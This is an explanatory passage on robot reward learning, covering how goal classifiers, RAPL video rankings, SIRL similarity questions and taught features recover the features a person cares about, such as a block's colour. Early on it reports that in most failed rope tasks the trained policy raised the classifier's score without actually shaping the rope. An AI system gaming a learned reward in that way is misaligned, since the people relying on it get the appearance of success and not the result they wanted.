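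Training on earlier tasks can also teach the classifier to ignore a feature the person cares about. In a rope-shaping task, the researchers gave the rope one of five colours at random, to teach the classifier that only shape counts. Someone who sends five photographs of a red rope because they want a red rope will probably get a classifier that accepts any colour. More photographs of red ropes wouldn't show that colour matters, since someone who cared only about shape could send the same ones.

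A photograph of a near miss can show that a feature matters. If Ben adds a picture of the blue block on the tray, marked "not done", and it differs from the successes only in colour, then colour must matter. The paper describes failures as time-consuming and counterintuitive to provide, so its method doesn't ask for them. That is fair if the person has to supply many, but one or two well-chosen near misses could show that a feature matters, which successes alone can't. The classifier also had errors that training could exploit. In most of the rope tasks that went badly, the policy raised the classifier's score without getting the rope into the right shape.

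### Ranking attempts

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, used rankings to correct the distance itself, with a method called RAPL. They define a representation by the comparisons it implies. For videos $i$, $j$ and $k$, the triplet $(i,j,k)$ belongs to the representation if

$$d(i,j)<d(i,k)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the embedded videos. The robot's representation matches the person's if both contain the same triplets. This definition is better suited to judging success than the score with $F$, because shrinking the colour coordinate can change which of two videos is closer. And if every result the person accepts is closer to the goal than every result they reject, some success threshold works, although the triplets don't reveal its value.

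In practice the person ranks three videos by preference. RAPL takes the best as the reference and assumes that the second-best is more similar to it than the worst is. It models the probability of this answer as

$$P=\frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)}+e^{-d(i,k)}}$$

Suppose Ben's favourite video ends with the red block on the tray. His second choice ends the same way except that the arm is in a different place, and its distance from the favourite is 0.8. His last choice ends with the blue block, at a distance of 0.2. The model gives his ranking a probability of only 35%. Training raises that probability by making the arm's position count for less and the block's colour count for more.

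The assumption that preference implies similarity is rough. If all three videos show results Ben finds unacceptable, the least bad one becomes the reference, and he has to decide whether a blue block on the tray is better or worse than a red one on the floor. His answer then reflects how much he dislikes each mistake.

After training, RAPL rewards the robot for resembling a video the person likes. It treats each video as a set of embedded frames and finds the cheapest way to match one set to the other, a calculation known as optimal transport. With $c$ for the cost of matching two frames and $\mu^*_{t,t'}$ for the share that the best matching assigns to the pair, the reward at time $t$ is

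$$r_t=-\sum_{t'}c\big(\phi(o_t),\phi(o^{+}_{t'})\big)\,\mu^*_{t,t'}$$

where $o_t$ is the robot's frame and $o^{+}_{t'}$ a frame of the preferred video. The total doesn't depend on the order of the frames. A robot that puts a cup down and one that picks it up, frame for frame in reverse, would get the same score, so the method still needs a separate check of the final state.

Tian and colleagues first tested RAPL in X-Magical, a simple simulated world where an agent pushes objects into a goal area. One simulated person wanted the agent to keep out of a forbidden zone, and another wanted it to push two objects together instead of one at a time. A baseline used the ordinary latent distance to a goal image, in an embedding trained on 500 demonstrations. It gave high rewards to agents that made progress towards the goal in ways the person disliked, such as crossing the zone, which a picture of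 the finished scene can't show. With 150 rankings, RAPL reached success rates of about 80% and 60% on the two tasks, close to the results with the person's true reward.

In these tests they started from a network trained on ImageNet and tuned only a final linear layer, $W$. If $f$ and $f'$ are the frozen features of two images, the new squared Euclidean distance between them is

$$(f-f')^{\top}W^{\top}W(f-f')$$

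Such a layer can only reweight and mix what the network already stores, but that can be enough. In the toy embedding with $w=0.04$, no threshold worked when the arm could harmlessly rest 0.3 away. If $W$ multiplies colour by 5 and the arm's position by 0.2, the blue block moves to a distance of 1 and the arm's harmless offset shrinks to 0.06, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them.

They used the same training setup for a simulated Franka arm. Here the comparisons with other embeddings are informative, because all but direct reward prediction used the same matching reward. The table gives the rank correlation between each learned reward and the person's true reward:

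| Reward | Pushing two objects together | The same among distracting objects |
|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Predicting the reward directly from rankings | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet encoder, no tuning | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Masked autoencoder | −0.10 | 0.08 |

Policies trained with RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time on the first task and 65% on the second, while none of the alternatives got much above 10%. The untuned ImageNet encoder has the same frozen layers as RAPL, so those layers must already have contained the features that mattered, but its distance gave them too little weight. This is some of the best evidence that a little feedback from a person can fix an underweighted feature. Even 25 rankings gave 45% success on the first task.

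The evidence has two weaknesses. The "person" was a formula that ranked the videos by a known reward, without the fatigue or changes of mind that affect a real person's rankings. The policies also received the objects' true positions, so the success rates measure the quality of the reward, not how well a robot would do from camera images alone. The second task is also relevant to Ben, because its simulated person cared about the objects' shape and not their colour, which means training encouraged the encoder to discount colour.

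### Twenty rankings from a real person

The follow-up, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* by Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), used human rankings instead of the formula and a real robot arm instead of the simulator. The robot had to lift a cup by its handle, pick up a bag of chips by its edge without crushing it, and take a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl. Its starting policy could do these tasks but often did them in ways the person disliked.

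Ranking videos of a real robot is slow. Collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day. Tian and colleagues therefore asked for 20 per task, trained RAPL on them, and had RAPL produce another 200 rankings automatically. They then tuned the policy with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred actions more likely without running reinforcement learning. The person judged the robot's behaviour in 15 new arrangements per task. These are the shares they approved of:

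| Source of the rankings used to tune the policy | Cup | Fork | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 rankings by the person | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL, from 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Directly predicted reward, from 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Directly predicted reward, from 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With 15 trials, a rate near one half has a margin of error of about 25 points, so most differences between neighbouring rows could be chance, but the improvement on the cup is too large for that. Averaged over the three tasks, RAPL with 20 human rankings matched the policy tuned on 100, while predicting the reward directly from the same 20 gave no improvement over the starting policy. A small amount of feedback seems to be more useful for correcting a distance than for learning a reward from scratch.

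These tasks are about how the robot handles an object. None of them covers a robot that finishes with the wrong object, and a reward trained on 20 rankings could easily miss a mistake that doesn't appear in any of the ranked videos.

### Asking about features directly

Rankings depend on a task, but some features matter to people in many tasks. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, asked people which two of three robot movements were most alike, without telling them which movement would be better. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the pair a person picks and $N$ the odd one out. Training minimises

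$$\max\big(d(P_1,P_2)-d(P_1,N)+\alpha,\,0\big)$$

plus the same term with $P_1$ and $P_2$ swapped. The loss reaches zero once the similar pair is closer together than either is to $N$, by a margin of at least $\alpha$. Each person's preferences then train a separate reward on top of the shared embedding. Ana and Ben could use the same embedding, with Ana's reward ignoring colour and Ben's counting it.

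Bobu and colleagues had ten people each answer 100 similarity questions about a simulated arm. The embedding trained on the answers predicted two relevant features, the arm's distance from a table and from a laptop, about twice as accurately as an untrained network. It also worked for people whose answers were left out of training. But the researchers had told the participants what the two features were, so the study didn't test whether the questions can reveal features that nobody has named.

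Some participants struggled when both features changed at once. Suppose one movement keeps a cup upright near the laptop, a second keeps it upright far from the laptop, and a third tilts it near the laptop. The first matches the second in tilt and the third in distance. A person's choice of which is more similar to the first depends on which difference seems bigger, and that may depend on what task the person has in mind.

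Teaching a single feature avoids this problem. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), the robot starts with a short list of features and watches for corrections that the list can't explain. It assumes the person chooses a correction with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the reward computed from the known features, and estimates $\beta$ from the person's correction. If $\beta$ is low, the correction looks almost random given those features, and the robot asks the person to teach the missing one.

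To teach "distance from the laptop", the person moves the arm from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance, about ten times from different starting points. The feature should fall steadily during each movement, so every earlier position ranks above every later one. An average trace of 39 positions gives $39\times38/2=741$ comparisons, and ten traces, which take a few minutes to record, give over 7,000. When 12 people taught three features this way in a simulator, their results were much closer to an expert's than to an untrained network's. All 12 had technical backgrounds, and the researchers again told them which features to teach.

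The effort grows with the number of features. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) built rewards entirely from taught features, using up to ten traces per feature and one to three demonstrations per task. A reward with three features could need 30 traces. A low $\beta$ is also ambiguous because, as Bobu and colleagues note in their 2024 review, a clumsy push can look like a missing feature.

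Neither method has been shown to work from camera images. Both used measured positions and angles, and Bobu and colleagues had trouble even with 27 of these measurements. Positions and orientations were correlated, so they trained each feature on only one of the two. Colour is also a problem because moving the arm can't turn a red block blue. Ben would need another way to show the feature changing, perhaps by lining up blocks from red to blue.

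It would be much easier for Ben to say "colour matters". CLAY already turns such a phrase into a new distance on a fixed embedding. A language model could also choose the features from a description of the task. Given that Ben is sorting blocks by colour, it might keep colour and position and drop shadows. This takes Ben almost no effort, but the model has to connect each word with the right part of the image. Robometer and RoboReward failed to do that with "top" and "middle" drawers. The model also has to guess about everything Ben leaves out, such as which way the label should face.

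The system can instead ask the person which features matter. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023) begins with an attempt the person has marked as a failure and one demonstration of what the robot should have done. The system edits the starting scene, for example by changing an object's colour or shape, and reruns the policy, looking for the smallest edit that brings the policy's actions close to the demonstration. If a robot fails with a blue mug but would have succeeded with a red one, the colour caused the failure, and the person can say whether colour should matter.

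This search finds features that the policy reacts to when it shouldn't (distractor sensitivity). It can't find a feature that the policy ignores, because editing that feature doesn't change the policy's actions. Detecting over-invariance requires the earlier kind of search, which looks for scenes that differ from the goal but have a small latent distance to it. For ten two-valued features, the person's verdicts on ten pictures, each with one feature changed, would identify which of the 1,024 possible sets of features matters to them. This only works for properties that the system can edit in the scene.

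### When a relevant feature never varies

Suppose Ben cares about colour, but every block in the pictures, videos and questions is red. His answers can't show that he would reject a blue one. How the agent then treats colour depends on the method.

Whether a learned goal classifier ignores colour depends on the earlier tasks. If colour mattered in many of them, the classifier may treat the constant red as part of the goal. If colour never mattered, as in the rope task, the classifier will probably accept blue.

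With rankings, colour tends to keep whatever influence it had before. For a squared Euclidean distance with a trainable last layer, the gradient of the distance with respect to $W$ is

$$2W(f-f')(f-f')^{\top}$$

Let $v$ be the direction in which the frozen features store colour. If no two training images differ along $v$, then $(f-f')^{\top}v=0$ for every pair. The gradient multiplied by $v$ is then zero, so $Wv$ never changes, and the weight of colour stays the same however many videos Ben ranks. Similarity questions have the same weakness. It is almost as bad if colour varies only together with shape, because Ben's rankings can't show which of the two he cares about.

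A person can tell the system that a feature matters even if the examples don't vary in it, as long as the system can already detect that feature in the image. But the person has to think of the feature, or the system has to ask about it.

| What the person provides | Human effort in the experiments | What it can recover | If every block shown is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal images, with a classifier trained on other tasks | 5 images, plus about 70 labelled examples for each of 122 earlier tasks | Features like those that mattered before | Earlier tasks decide whether colour counts |
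| Rankings | 20 per task with a real person | Stored features that affect the ranking, including how the robot moves | Colour keeps its old weight |
| Similarity answers | 100 from each of ten people | Features that people notice across tasks | Colour keeps its old weight |
| Taught features | About 10 traces per feature | Features the person can make stronger or weaker | The person has to bring in other colours |
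| Words or yes-or-no answers | One statement or answer per feature | Features the system can name or edit | Colour counts if someone raises it |

An engineer can combine these with little effort by adding, before Ben ranks anything, a few videos that each differ from a good result in one respect. Even a small set of rankings might then show what matters to him. The engineer still has to choose which differences to include, and a feature that neither of them thinks of will keep the weight the encoder gave it.
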